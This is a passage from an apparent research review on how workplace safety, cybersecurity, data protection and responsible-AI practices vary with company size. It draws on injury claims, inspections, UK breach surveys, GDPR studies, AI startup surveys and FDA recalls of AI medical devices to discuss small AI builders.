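In New Zealand, by contrast, a public insurer covers everybody's injuries, and the health professional who treats the patient sends in the claim. Poland (2017), in *Safety in numbers?*, linked these claims to tax records of how many people each firm employed. She looked mainly at more serious claims, which paid for something beyond treatment, such as lost earnings. With all industries combined, there was almost no pattern by firm size. Firms with one to five staff had 10.7 claims a year per 1,000 employees, and firms with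 250 or more had 12.1.

The average combined industries with opposite trends. In manufacturing, the rate rose steadily with firm size, from 12.6 to 28.2. In farming, forestry and fishing, it fell gradually. Only construction had the mid-size peak that other researchers had reported, with 21.5 claims in the smallest firms, 32.3 in those with 20 to 49 staff and 17.0 in the largest.

Poland found no sign that small firms under-reported injuries more than large ones. If their workers were passing off work injuries as leisure injuries, small firms should have had unusually many leisure claims, but they had slightly fewer. She also checked people who had told a separate survey that a work injury had kept them from their usual activities for more than a week. Of those in firms with fewer than 20 staff, 27% had no matching claim, compared with 30% in firms with 250 or more.

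The two countries probably differ because of who reports injuries. American employers write their own injury logs, while in New Zealand the employer has little say in whether a doctor sends in a form. Reporting of mistakes by AI products is closer to the American case, and possibly worse, since a client's complaint tends to go no further than the lawyer or doctor who used the product.

Poland also reports a survey in which New Zealand employers scored their own safety practice out of 40. Firms with one to five staff gave themselves 32.9, and firms with 100 or more gave themselves 30.7. In the smallest firms, 72% of respondents were owner-operators rating their own businesses, whereas a health and safety manager usually answered for the largest. In the smallest firms, 19% strongly agreed that formal audits were a normal part of the business, compared with 55% of the largest. This was the question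 least open to opinion.

### Random inspections in California

The surveys can't separate the effect of inspections on safety from differences in the kinds of firms inspectors visit. California's regulator made it possible to test that effect by picking some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. All were single-site firms in dangerous industries between 1996 and 2006.

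After inspection, firms had 9.4% fewer injuries, and the cost of their injuries fell by 26%. The decline lasted at least five years. The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of using OSHA's injury logs because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which would make the firms look more dangerous than before. They found no effect on sales, jobs, credit ratings or survival.

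The researchers did not have the original list from which the regulator drew its names, so they built the comparison group by matching on industry, region and number of staff. The Department of Labor's review therefore rates the experiment's causal evidence as moderate.

The study provides little evidence about firm size. Its sample included no firms with fewer than ten staff, and the average firm had 34. Levine told Congress that the result was similar in several subsets of the data, but Scientific American's *Job Killer?* reports that the team wanted further research into which sizes of business benefit most.

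Federal OSHA also chose some of its inspections by lottery, but only among workplaces with at least 40 staff. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* estimates that inspections reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). That estimate is conservative because inspectors later visited about a quarter of the workplaces that had lost the lottery. The published paper by Johnson and colleagues estimates a 9% reduction over five years. The smallest American firms are largely missing from this research because regulators rarely inspect them at random. RAND notes that OSHA exempts workplaces with fewer than 11 workers from its routine programme.

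The California result does help to choose between the theories. Firms cut their injuries substantially after a single inspection and suffered no measurable financial harm, so cheap precautions must have been available beforehand. Limited assets and the cost of precautions are therefore poor explanations for why firms had not taken them. Either the firms did not know about the precautions, or nothing had pushed them to act. An inspector provides both knowledge and a push, and the study doesn't show which one reduced injuries.

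### What carries over to software

The lesson for AI builders is that a safety gap between small and large firms can come from practices that a small firm is able to change. In the Canadian survey, a small firm with adequate policies and no serious hazards was as safe as a large one, and a large firm with inadequate policies and serious hazards was as dangerous as a small one. A clinic choosing between two AI products would therefore learn more by asking how each builder tests its software than by asking how many people work there.

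Several features of workplace safety don't carry over to AI builders, including who gets hurt. The owner of a joinery knows the person using the saw and has to deal with any injury, while the founders of FutureClinic may never meet a patient. If small independent firms in the RAND study were safer because the owner was present, an AI builder would have that protection only against harms its founders can see.

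Workplace injury rates also use a denominator that doesn't suit software. They divide by the number of workers because each worker is a person who can be hurt. A rate per employee would make a small AI builder with many users look very unsafe and a large one with few users look very safe. The sensible rate for an AI product is harm per use, which almost nobody publishes.

AI applications are also harder to inspect than factories. An inspector walking through a factory can see a missing machine guard, but a model that invents a fact in one petition out of 10,000 would look fine in a brief inspection. A tester would need to run about 30,000 realistic cases to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Inspections of AI applications also go out of date more easily, because a change of model can make last month's results worthless, whereas a guard stays bolted in place.

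An injured employee can claim compensation whether or not the employer was at fault, and the employer or its insurer pays. A client who loses a visa because of a wrong date has no comparable scheme to claim from.

Small software firms could find it easier than other small businesses to learn from failures. Poland's review of earlier research notes that accidents are rare in any one small business, and that owners tend to blame a serious one on bad luck or the employee's own mistake. A ten-person workshop may go years without an accident to learn from, while a four-person AI builder with hundreds of customers could collect more examples of failure in a month than the workshop does in a decade, if it records them and somebody has time to read the log.

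## Surveys of privacy and security practice by company size

Rules on privacy and computer security apply more directly to AI builders than factory rules do, because AI builders handle client records every day. The most useful survey of how firms follow them is DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an annual study for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Home Office. Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses by phone and online between August and December 2025, and weighted the answers to match the country's employers. The sample had 1,154 micro businesses (1 to 9 staff), 507 small ones (10 to 49), 296 medium ones (50 to 249) and 155 large ones, and excluded sole traders. The margin of error is at most about 3 percentage points for micro businesses and 8.5 for large ones.

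### Where the gap is widest and narrowest

| Practice | Micro | Small | Medium | Large | Large minus micro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security training for staff in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% | 70 |
| Formal security policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% | 58 |
| Business continuity plan that covers security | 29% | 44% | 73% | 85% | 56 |
| Formal incident response plan | 21% | – | 57% | 76% | 55 |
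| Two-factor login | 43% | – | 79% | 90% | 47 |
| Board member responsible for security | 29% | 37% | 52% | 68% | 39 |
| Review of risks from immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% | 36 |
| Outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% | −2 |

The gaps between small and large firms are widest in training and written plans and narrowest in protections that a firm can buy ready-made. Some form of backup is used by 88% of all businesses and 90% of large ones, and 81% of all businesses have up-to-date malware protection, compared with 93% of large ones. The figures for all businesses are close to those for micro businesses, because roughly four in five UK employers are micro businesses. Micro businesses also hire outside security firms about as often as large ones, which tend to have their own specialists.

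This is roughly what the fixed-cost argument predicts. Somebody has to write an incident plan whether the firm has five staff or 500, while antivirus software comes mostly ready to use. But part of the gap comes from the choice of questions, as it did with safety committees, because the surveys ask about practices such as formal training sessions, which are of little use to two founders who share a desk.

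Two-factor login is a fairer test because it works as well for two people as for 200. It is nearly free, so the 47-point gap probably comes from a lack of knowledge or time, not money. The share of micro businesses using it rose from 35% to 43% in a year, so the obstacle can't be very great. Some of the firms without it are cafés and hairdressers with little to protect, and skipping it may be reasonable for them.

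Software companies appear better prepared than their size would suggest. In the information and communication sector, 49% of businesses had a formal incident response plan, against 25% of businesses overall. If four in five firms in that sector are micro businesses, more than a third of them must have a plan, even if every larger firm has one. The sector figure comes from 81 businesses and could be off by about 12 points either way. A typical micro-startup selling AI tools is probably better prepared than the 21% in the table suggests, but less prepared than a large firm.

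The gap between small and large businesses is smaller in percentage points for supplier review, partly because fewer than half of large businesses do it. Supplier review matters more to AI application builders than to most firms because builders rely heavily on their suppliers.

### Why large firms report more breaches

In the same survey, 42% of micro businesses and 69% of large ones reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. The firms with the weakest practices were the least likely to report one, but reporting depends on how often firms are attacked and how often they notice.

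Ipsos counted attempted attacks as well as successful ones, so a business was counted if it had received a single phishing email. Of the businesses that reported any attack or attempt, 51% reported only phishing emails. Large firms have more inboxes and better-known names for criminals to use, and 47% of them reported somebody impersonating the firm or its staff, compared with 12% of all businesses.

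Exposure to attacks can't rise in proportion to headcount. If every employee had the same independent chance of receiving and noticing an attack, a rate of 42% in a five-person firm would mean about 10% per person. Practically every firm of 250 would report at least one attack, yet 31% of large firms reported none. Either many attacks target the firm rather than the individual, or large firms' filters stop many emails before anybody sees them.

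Detection also differs by company size. DSIT found that 91% of large businesses used monitoring tools or watched user activity, compared with 48% of all businesses, and it suggests that smaller firms may be worse at identifying breaches. For detection to explain the whole gap in reported breaches, about 39% of the micro businesses that were attacked would need to have noticed nothing all year. That seems unlikely for phishing, which is visible to the people who receive it, but more plausible for intruders who quietly copy files.

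Among businesses that noticed an attack, 19% suffered a consequence such as stolen money or locked files, with no difference by size. If small firms overlooked mainly harmless attempts, a larger share of the attacks they noticed should have caused a loss. Differences in exposure therefore probably explain much of the gap in ordinary attacks, unless small firms also overlook damaging ones. Only about a hundred large firms had noticed an attack, so the comparison could miss a moderate difference.

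Among firms that suffered a consequence, the median cost of the worst attack was £560 for micro and small businesses and £570 for medium and large ones, and a similar cost is a much greater burden for a company of four people than for a large one.

### Safeguards for AI

DSIT first asked about AI in this round. About 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices to manage AI's risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year and 31% had no such plans.

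The main report doesn't break down the 24% by size, but it does give adoption rates of 39% for medium businesses and 45% for large ones, against 21% overall. Most employers are micro businesses, so the 24% mostly describes them, and the figure for large firms could be much higher without raising the average much. The 24% also covers firms that were only considering AI and had little reason to have safeguards yet, so practice among actual users may be somewhat better.

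These firms buy AI products, and the question covered only security. A law firm could answer yes because it forbids staff to paste client files into a chatbot, even if it never checks whether the chatbot's answers are right.

### Data protection in the smallest firms

DSIT leaves out the smallest businesses, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, includes them. Its *Data Controller Study 2025* surveyed 2,320 organisations that hold personal data. In the representative sample, 72% were sole traders, 20% had two to nine employees and 0.3% had more than 250.

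Awareness differed only slightly by size. Before the survey, 62% of sole traders had heard of the ICO, as had 64% of micro organisations and 74% of large ones. Among all respondents, 78% felt very or fairly familiar with data protection law, compared with 82% in large private firms. The gap was wider for those who felt very familiar with it, at 18% of all respondents and 39% in large private firms. A quarter of organisations didn't know that they might have to register with the ICO, and another 7% knew but hadn't registered.

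Few small firms found the law a burden. Only 20% of organisations reported any cost of complying, and most of those spent less than £1,000 in the year. Some 31% said the law had constrained their core activities, compared with 59% of large organisations and 70% of medium ones. EU-OSHA's survey of workplace safety had a similar result. Small firms may find the law less of a burden because they hold less data and so have less to do, or because they do little to comply.

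The ICO also asked how many people's data each organisation had processed in the past year:

| People whose data the organisation processed | Sole traders | Micro (2–9 staff) | Small | Medium | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 100 | 65% | 33% | 17% | 7% | 1% |
| 100 to 999 | 27% | 30% | 28% | 15% | 9% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 6% | 20% | 25% | 26% | 17% |
| More than 10,000 | 1% | 11% | 22% | 42% | 54% |
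| Don't know | 1% | 6% | 7% | 11% | 19% |

Across the economy, headcount is a fair guide to how many people an organisation holds data on, but about one micro organisation in nine held data on more than 10,000 people. Kalinda, the two-person company that serves class-action lawyers, may well be among them, and so may many other AI builders.

Studies of small firms in other European countries are weaker. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies of every size. *GDPR Compliance Challenges in Croatian Micro, Small and Medium Sized Enterprises* (Mladinić, Vukić and Rončević, 2023) reports a survey on compliance among 345 Croatian firms, more than half of which had ten or fewer employees. Two of the three researchers work for the Croatian regulator. The survey found the same split between protections that firms can buy and work that takes staff time. About 95% of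 firms used firewalls, passwords and antivirus software, but only 35% had a policy for data breaches and 21% had ever assessed the impact of a risky use of data. Of the firms that used subcontractors, 42% had the contracts the law requires.

The researchers invited 36,983 firms, and fewer than 1% took part. Firms that care about privacy were presumably more likely to answer, in which case the true figures are worse. The study doesn't break its results down by firm size.

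Magdziarczyk and Widera (2024), in *Analysis of the Characteristics Conditioning the Implementation of the GDPR*, asked 425 firms in the Polish region of Opole how well they had adapted to the regulation. Firm size had a statistically significant but weak relation to self-rating, with a Cramér's V of 0.17 on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one).

However, the published analysis covers only the 300 firms that rated their own compliance at least "sufficient". The 125 excluded firms were 124 of the 375 micro firms, one of the 37 small firms and none of the 13 medium ones. So a third of micro firms considered their compliance inadequate, compared with one of the 50 larger firms, and the published analysis leaves out most of that difference. The pattern is less regular at the top of the scale. Counting all 425 firms, 21% of micro firms rated themselves "very good", compared with 16%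 of small firms and 10 of the 13 medium ones.

A firm's age mattered about as much as its size. Among the 300 firms, 38% of those in business for six years or more chose "very good", compared with 24% of those in their first two years. Magdziarczyk and Widera tested size and age separately, so their results can't show whether small firms do worse because they are small or because they are new.

### How far to trust the answers

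A survey can establish fairly well whether a firm has a document or a responsible person, but it is much worse at showing whether either helps. DSIT also held 44 longer interviews and found that most of the organisations had some kind of incident response plan, but few had tested it thoroughly. The 76% of large firms with a formal plan may therefore include many that would struggle in a real incident.

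Respondents also misunderstand the questions. In interviews with 20 organisations after the survey, the ICO's researchers often found that a firm claiming to use a technology such as AI or anonymisation wasn't using it in the sense the survey meant, or wasn't using it on personal data. More than half of private firms with over 250 employees reported that more than 250 full-time staff were responsible for data protection, probably because they thought it was everybody's job.

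The person who answers the survey also differs by company size. In a micro business it is usually the owner or another senior manager, who knows what everyone does but may not know what good security looks like. Only 3% of DSIT's respondents from micro businesses had an IT job. In a large firm, an IT director knows the policy but may not know whether each department follows it.

The existence of a risk assessment is weak evidence of its quality. In *Evidence-based GDPR Optimisation* (2026), a survey by the Austrian privacy campaign group noyb, 82% of data protection professionals at companies that hold data said that risk assessments reach a predefined result. Most of the 510 respondents worked in organisations with at least 500 staff. If they are right, large firms' lead in paperwork is greater than their lead in protection. But noyb recruited respondents through its own newsletter and social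 media, and found that they had reported more hours of privacy work than a working week contains.

Audits avoid some of these problems because an outsider examines the evidence. In 2016 and 2017, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) audited 166 organisations that health privacy law covers directly, such as clinics and insurers, and 41 of their vendors. According to Healthcare Innovation's *OCR HIPAA Audit Report Highlights Risk Management Shortcomings* (2020), 94% of the organisations and 88% of the vendors failed to manage security risks properly. HHS (2020) reported that most had also failed at the earlier step of analysing those risks. These were basic failures, since HHS had asked for documents on a handful of requirements.

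HHS's *HIPAA Audits Industry Report* compares types of organisation, and its headline figures don't separate a two-doctor practice from a hospital chain. A test that 94% of organisations fail also can't reveal much difference between them. There is little evidence specific to small practices. California Dental Association's *OCR audits of 166 health care entities reveal most failed to comply* notes that most audited organisations mishandled patients' requests for their own records. It also mentions two small providers, in Virginia and Colorado, that paid $10,000 and $3,500 in 2020 to settle cases of this kind. Those cases show that the regulator pursues small practices, but not that small practices break the rules more often than large ones.

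The vendors' results are more relevant to AI builders, because a builder that handles patient records for a clinic is in the same legal position as they are. HealthITSecurity's *OCR* quotes the finding that vendors scored about the same as healthcare organisations on risk analysis and risk management. It adds that 32 of the 41 vendors reported never having had a breach of unsecured patient data. About 36 had failed on risk management, so at least 27 failed on it but reported no breach. Some of these were surely lucky, and others may not have been checking for breaches.

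### What moves firms to comply

Fear of fines has some effect. noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* describes another survey of professionals, in which 67.4% said a fine against their own company would make its leaders more likely to comply, and 61.5% said the same of fines against other organisations. noyb campaigns for tougher enforcement, so it has an interest in this result, but the Croatian regulator's records are consistent with it. The regulator received 859 requests for advice in the first half of 2018 and 2,605 in the second, after the GDPR took effect and the media had warned of fines of up to €20 million. Requests from small firms later fell. Mladinić and colleagues attribute this partly to the pandemic and the regulator's training, and partly to a belief among small firms that they were too small for the regulator to notice.

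*UKBDS 2024 Data protection policy qualitative research findings* (2025), based on 80 Ipsos interviews with British businesses, reports that some smaller firms were nervous about contacting the ICO for help in case it looked into their own practices. One micro manufacturer that received a request for personal data searched Google and then asked its accountant. Smaller firms mostly reacted to events, such as a cyber-attack on themselves or a similar business. Others acted because an accountant or lawyer told them to, or because they wanted to bid for a large contract. Many outsourced data protection. One paid £83 a month for a part-time data protection officer, while a large technology company spent £40,000 a year on its own staff.

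Legal, financial and technical firms were more proactive, and some saw good data protection as part of being professional. This is mildly encouraging for AI builders whose founders come from those fields. But Ipsos interviewed only businesses that had taken some step on data protection in the past year, so the least careful firms aren't in the study.

Customer demands may be the most direct pressure on small builders. DSIT found that 41% of large businesses required their suppliers to hold a security certificate or standard, up from 21% a year earlier, compared with 11% of all businesses. When buying software, 69% of large businesses considered security to a large extent, but only 22% of all businesses did. Another 38% said it wasn't a major concern because they bought from established companies, treating age and reputation as evidence of good security. A builder that sells only to solo lawyers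 and small clinics may never face this pressure, since only 12% of micro businesses review supplier risks.

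## Surveys and interviews with AI startups

Research on AI companies is newer than research on factories or data protection, and most of it consists of interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build AI for companies. The studies deal with "responsible AI", a loose term for work on fairness, privacy, safety and explaining what a system does. This work overlaps with safety practice, but researchers have paid far more attention to biased outputs than to problems such as invented facts.

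### Startups and large technology companies

Deng and colleagues conclude that startups find it harder than large technology companies to get support for this work. They cite six studies, including two from 2021. Crockett and colleagues found that people in startups and small businesses saw the point of checking their models for bias but could do little of it because of the pressure to keep the company alive. Hopkins and Booth's *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* attributes the difficulty to limited resources.

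Six studies out of 161 are a weak basis for a comparison with large firms. At least four of the six looked at startups or other companies outside big tech, so the comparison mostly relies on separate projects that asked different people different questions. Large companies have problems too. In more than 120 of the 161 studies, responsible AI got less priority than other development work. The specialist teams in large companies are often badly understaffed, and some of their members feared that their work was turning into box-ticking.

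Studies since 2023 have found more specialist jobs, written procedures and routine fairness tests than earlier studies did. Most of these need staff, so the gap in formal arrangements between a company of 5,000 people and a company of four has probably widened.

This research includes almost no application builders. Most of the studies concern predictive systems, such as software that scores loan applicants, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI.

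### What startups did with their principles

The most detailed survey of AI startups, reported in *Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022), was conducted in early 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT. Of the 3,790 startups contacted, 225 (6%) replied. The respondents were founders and senior executives, mostly in North America and Europe. Of the 160 firms analysed, 93 (58%) had a set of ethical AI principles. These firms trained their own algorithms, so they were builders, but not application builders in the present sense.

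Writing down principles takes little effort, so Bessen and colleagues also asked whether firms had ever given anything up to follow them. Of the 93 firms, 37 had turned down business because of their principles, 33 had stopped using some of their training data and 10 had dismissed an employee. More than half had done at least one of these. They didn't ask how much money was involved, and a founder who turned away a customer for being troublesome may well remember it as a decision made on principle.

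Startups with more than 50 staff were more likely to have principles (75%) than smaller ones (60%). Both figures are above the overall 58%, so they must leave out some firms, perhaps those that answered "don't know". According to the appendix, firms with fewer than 11 staff made up 28% of the startups with principles and 37% of those without. That means 26 of the 51 smallest firms had principles (51%), compared with 67 of the other 109 (61%). With so few firms, the ten-point gap could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 27 points lower for the smallest firms to 6 points higher.

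Bessen and colleagues' regressions put the effect of having fewer than 11 staff close to zero, but this means very little because they had first reweighted the sample so that firms with and without principles had the same proportion of small firms. That removes any simple size gap before the regression can estimate it. The reweighting matters less for two practices, considering diversity when choosing training data and offering training on bias. The smallest firms did 2 to 8 points better than the rest on these, but neither difference was statistically significant.

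Bessen and colleagues write in their summary that startups with later-stage funding from institutional investors were more likely to have principles, but their detailed results point the other way. Taken alone, such funding was associated with a 25-point lower chance of having principles. When the estimates from a fuller model are added up, even startups with both institutional investors and pre-2020 funding were about 17 points less likely to have principles than startups with neither. These estimates are rough because few firms had such investors, but they don't support the idea that investors were pushing startups towards written principles in 2021.

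Ties to other technology firms predicted adoption much better. Startups that worked with such firms to get data were 23 percentage points more likely to have AI principles, 23 points more likely to have turned down business because of them, and 15 points more likely to have dropped data. Bessen and colleagues suggest that large technology firms pass on their norms or prefer careful partners, but their survey question covered "other technology firms" of any size.

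Startups with GDPR experience were also 24 points more likely to have principles and 18 points more likely to have dropped training data. The second result is partly circular, because a startup that had deleted data to comply with the GDPR could count as experienced with it.

Written principles are a fairly weak indicator of everyday safeguards. Among startups that logged access to their data, 68% had written principles, compared with 59% of those that used legal contracts to protect it.

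### Who knows the rules

Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed 414 individuals instead of firms, across 43 countries, in August and September 2024. Two-thirds came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and the rest through online forums. About three-quarters had experience of developing AI products, and many of these built on rented models. Only 38 worked in companies of 1 to 5 staff, and another 53 in companies of 6 to 20. The survey paid Prolific respondents about $12.58 an hour, which is unlikely to have attracted many founders of funded startups.

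Baldwin and colleagues asked how familiar people were with eight sets of AI rules and standards, including the EU's AI Act. Among those with development experience, familiarity differed significantly by company size (p < 0.0001). People in companies of one to five staff and of more than 100 were the least familiar, and those in between were the most familiar. The same pattern appeared for ethical principles such as fairness and accountability, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

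Baldwin and colleagues suggest that the smallest companies lack resources, while large ones leave such matters to policy teams. If so, the same ignorance is more worrying in a small company. A developer at a company of 5,000 who has never read the AI Act may have a colleague who has, but at a company of three there may be nobody else to ask.

A peak in the middle also wouldn't fit the equation in the first section, which assumes that practice rises or falls steadily with the logarithm of headcount. Baldwin and colleagues had a similar problem. They used a statistical method to select the best predictors of familiarity from more than 140 candidates, and company size wasn't among those selected. But they had coded the size bands as ascending numbers, so the method could detect only a steady rise or fall.

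The surveys and interviews give no figures for actual precautions by company size, and the written answers suggest that an average would hide a lot of variation between companies. A manager at a company with fewer than five workers wrote that "to keep the information up to date is easy right now". A tester at another company, whose size is not given, said it did no risk assessments because it lacked the resources. Of 107 developers who said whether their company assessed ethics-related risks, 64.5% answered yes, but some of them described ordinary security checks or peer review.

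The Australian Government's *Responsible AI practices* dashboard tracks which responsible AI practices are most common among small and medium enterprises and where gaps remain. It doesn't compare these firms with large ones, so it can't be used to measure the size gap between builders. Also, most small businesses that use AI buy it from other companies, so the dashboard probably describes the customers of AI builders better than the builders.

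### Cheap and costly precautions

Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, studied product managers, who decide what a product should do and when it is ready for release. They interviewed 25 and surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs, asking which precautions they took when using generative AI. They then separated precautions that one person can take with few resources from those that need money, training or other people.

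| Precaution | Share taking it | Smith and colleagues' category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protecting data privacy | 47% | Cheap, individual |
| Taking training in responsible AI | 43% | Costly, collective |
| Asking about the model or its data to learn its limits | 38% | Cheap, individual |
| Documenting data and models | 31% | Cheap, individual |
| Using methods that explain the model's outputs | 30% | Costly, collective |
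| Testing for bias | 30% | Costly, collective |
| Auditing the AI tools | 25% | Costly, collective |
| Adversarial testing (trying to make the system misbehave) | 14% | Costly, collective |

Nearly 20% took no precautions. Cheap precautions were more common than costly ones, except for training, which was classified as costly but was the second most common.

The costly precautions also depended more on the employer. Where a company had a policy on generative AI, the odds that a respondent did adversarial testing were 14.4 times as high. A ratio of odds exaggerates the difference in likelihood. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, 43% of those with one would, which is 8.6 times the share. Clear incentives from the employer were associated with greater use of every precaution except protecting privacy and documenting data and models, where the differences were not statistically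 significant.

The survey covered AI users as well as builders, and only a fifth of respondents worked in IT. Its smallest size band was 1 to 49 staff, and Smith and colleagues adjusted for firm size but didn't report its effect, so the survey can't show whether tiny firms skip the costly precautions more often.

In a two-person company, taking a precaution needs less coordination, because no manager has to approve a test and no other team has to cooperate. A founder can spend an afternoon trying to trick the product into giving dangerous advice. But the company still needs expertise, since it takes a doctor to judge whether a treatment suggestion is dangerous. Deng and colleagues report that even companies with specialist responsible AI teams failed to get experts involved in testing because the budget was too small or the timing didn't work. Builders in law and healthcare whose founders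 trained in those professions have an advantage here.

Smith and colleagues also found in their interviews that some managers, usually at bigger organisations, did nothing because they assumed another team had dealt with the matter. One described "just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". A founder with one colleague can't easily make that mistake. Smith and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Sloane and Zakrzewski, which found that German AI startups put ethical practices into effect when they treated them as both an individual and a shared duty. Germany has an unusually strong tradition of group decision-making in companies, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

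Leadership commitment was associated with greater use of all eight precautions. The leadership of a tiny firm is one or two people, which suggests that safety practice varies more among small builders than among large ones, regardless of the average for each group.

The most common complaint in the survey was uncertainty about what responsible use looks like, at 77%, compared with 46% for a lack of resources or tools. The 77% looks too high, since another 27% reported no difficulties, which brings the total above 100%. Even so, the order matches the two-factor login figures for British small businesses, which suggested that money was probably not the main obstacle.

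### What customers require

Privacy ranks highest in all of this research. It came first in each of the four surveys of practitioners' priorities that Deng and colleagues found, 92% of the developers in Baldwin and colleagues' study were at least somewhat familiar with it as a principle, and it is the most common precaution in the table above. This is partly because basic privacy precautions are cheap and partly because laws and customers have required them for years, but the surveys don't show how much each reason contributes.

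Before a large company buys software, its security staff usually send the supplier a questionnaire, which can run to hundreds of questions. They ask how the supplier encrypts data, who can log in, which subcontractors it uses and how fast it reports a breach. A two-person company may get the same questionnaire as a company of 500. The supplier answers the questions itself, though a false answer can put it in breach of contract. Many customers also want a SOC 2 report from an independent auditor.

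HIPAA requires an American clinic that shares patient records with a software company to first get the company's written promise to protect the records, use them only for agreed purposes and report breaches. The company must get matching promises from any subcontractor that handles the records, including whoever hosts the AI model. Small suppliers are not exempt. A healthcare builder therefore can't send patient records to a cheaper model service until the new host has signed too, whereas a builder with less sensitive data could switch overnight. But most vendors in the HHS audits failed, so a signed contract doesn't guarantee that a vendor does what it promised.

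Banks face similar rules. In 2023, American regulators told them to vet outside suppliers before signing, write suitable protections into the contract and keep monitoring suppliers afterwards, with the closest scrutiny for the most critical services. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to include particular terms in their contracts with technology suppliers, such as a duty for the supplier to help when something goes wrong.

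A bank will also want to know whether a supplier is financially sound and what happens if it closes. A company with two founders and six months of cash may fail that check however well it tests its product. Such checks are one reason the smallest builders may end up with the customers who vet their suppliers least.

Some direct evidence shows that customer demand changes what AI companies do. Deng and colleagues cite two interview studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which work on explaining AI outputs gained support inside companies once customers asked for it. They also find that practitioners use the threat of regulation to persuade their bosses, and that this works best in companies with legal and compliance departments. A four-person startup has neither department, so it is more likely to hear about a rule from a customer.

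These demands are mostly about data and security, and much less about whether the product's output is correct. A clinic's privacy contract requires FutureClinic to protect a patient's chat, but not to measure how often the assistant fails to ask about a symptom. When customers do ask about the AI itself, the builder may not know the answer. Product managers told Smith and colleagues that model providers disclose too little about training data and built-in safeguards, and a small builder can tell customers only what its provider has published.

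### What investors require

Investors could in principle influence safety practices at builders too small to attract large customers. ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* reports a 2026 survey of 56 venture capital professionals worldwide. Nearly three-quarters thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices would do better financially. But only 14%, or about eight people, rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risks as good, and 27% thought they had enough expertise in-house. So an investor who asks a startup about testing may be unable to judge the answer.

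The article's author, Oliver Nixon, is head of research at Reframe Venture, which helped run the survey and offers investors training and a tool for checking AI risks. Investors who agree to take such a survey are also likely to be keener on the subject than most, so their low opinion of their own abilities is more believable than their enthusiasm.

About half of the investors expected the subject to come up the next time they raised money from pension funds and other institutions, so the pressure on startups may grow. ImpactAlpha does not report how many investors have refused to fund a company over its safety practice or made funding depend on better testing. Investors also do most of their checking before a funding round, which may come only every year or two, and a builder can change its AI model many times between rounds.

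## Audits and tests of the products themselves

Customers and investors mostly have to take a builder's word for how carefully it works, but outsiders can test its products or count how often they have to be corrected after sale. Researchers have done both for medical and legal AI, though they almost never record how many people work at the company.

### Recalls of medical AI

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked the 950 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale by November 2024 against the FDA's list of recalled devices. Companies had recalled 60 of the 950, some more than once, for 182 recalls in all. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls.

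Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. They had about 33 recalls for every 100 devices, compared with 3 for private companies. Repeated recalls of the same device exaggerate the gap. But when Lee and colleagues counted each device once and adjusted for clinical testing, year of clearance and medical specialty, a public company's device still had 5.9 times the odds of a recall as a private company's (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6).

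This result is only weak evidence in favor of small companies, because a stock listing is a poor measure of size. The private group can include two-person startups and family-owned manufacturers with thousands of staff, and some listed companies are small.

Recalls also depend on how widely hospitals use a device, because a fault has more chances to appear in 2,000 hospitals than in ten. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) note in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* that earlier recall studies had not adjusted for this. It seems to matter here, since a recall at a public company covered about 10,500 units on average, compared with about 1,500 at a private company.

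Public companies may also make more physical equipment. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices and found that companies had recalled 2.1% of the software-only devices and 12.1% of those that combined software with hardware. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for this difference, but it probably can't explain the whole gap. Even if public companies had made all the combined devices, their products would be only about 3.4 times as likely to be recalled as private companies' products at these rates.

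Companies start most recalls themselves, so careful ones may recall products more often. Recall counts also leave out software updates that the maker didn't label as recalls, so a startup that quickly fixes an error with an update could have no recalls on record.

Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push public companies to launch too quickly, but startups with venture capital face similar pressure. The difference in use seems more likely to explain much of the gap, although nobody has measured how much.

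In the same study, 40% of private companies' recalled devices lacked clinical validation (a test on patients or on their past records), compared with 77.7% for established public companies and 96.9% for smaller public ones. So the smaller public companies looked worse than the established ones, but the private companies looked better than both.

These percentages cover only recalled devices, so they don't show how often each kind of company tests its products. They are also probably percentages of recalls rather than devices, since 6 of 15, 80 of 103 and 62 of 64 reproduce all three, and the denominators add up to the 182 recalls. If so, the private figure is based on only 15 recalls, and a single device with many recalls could have changed any of the three percentages.

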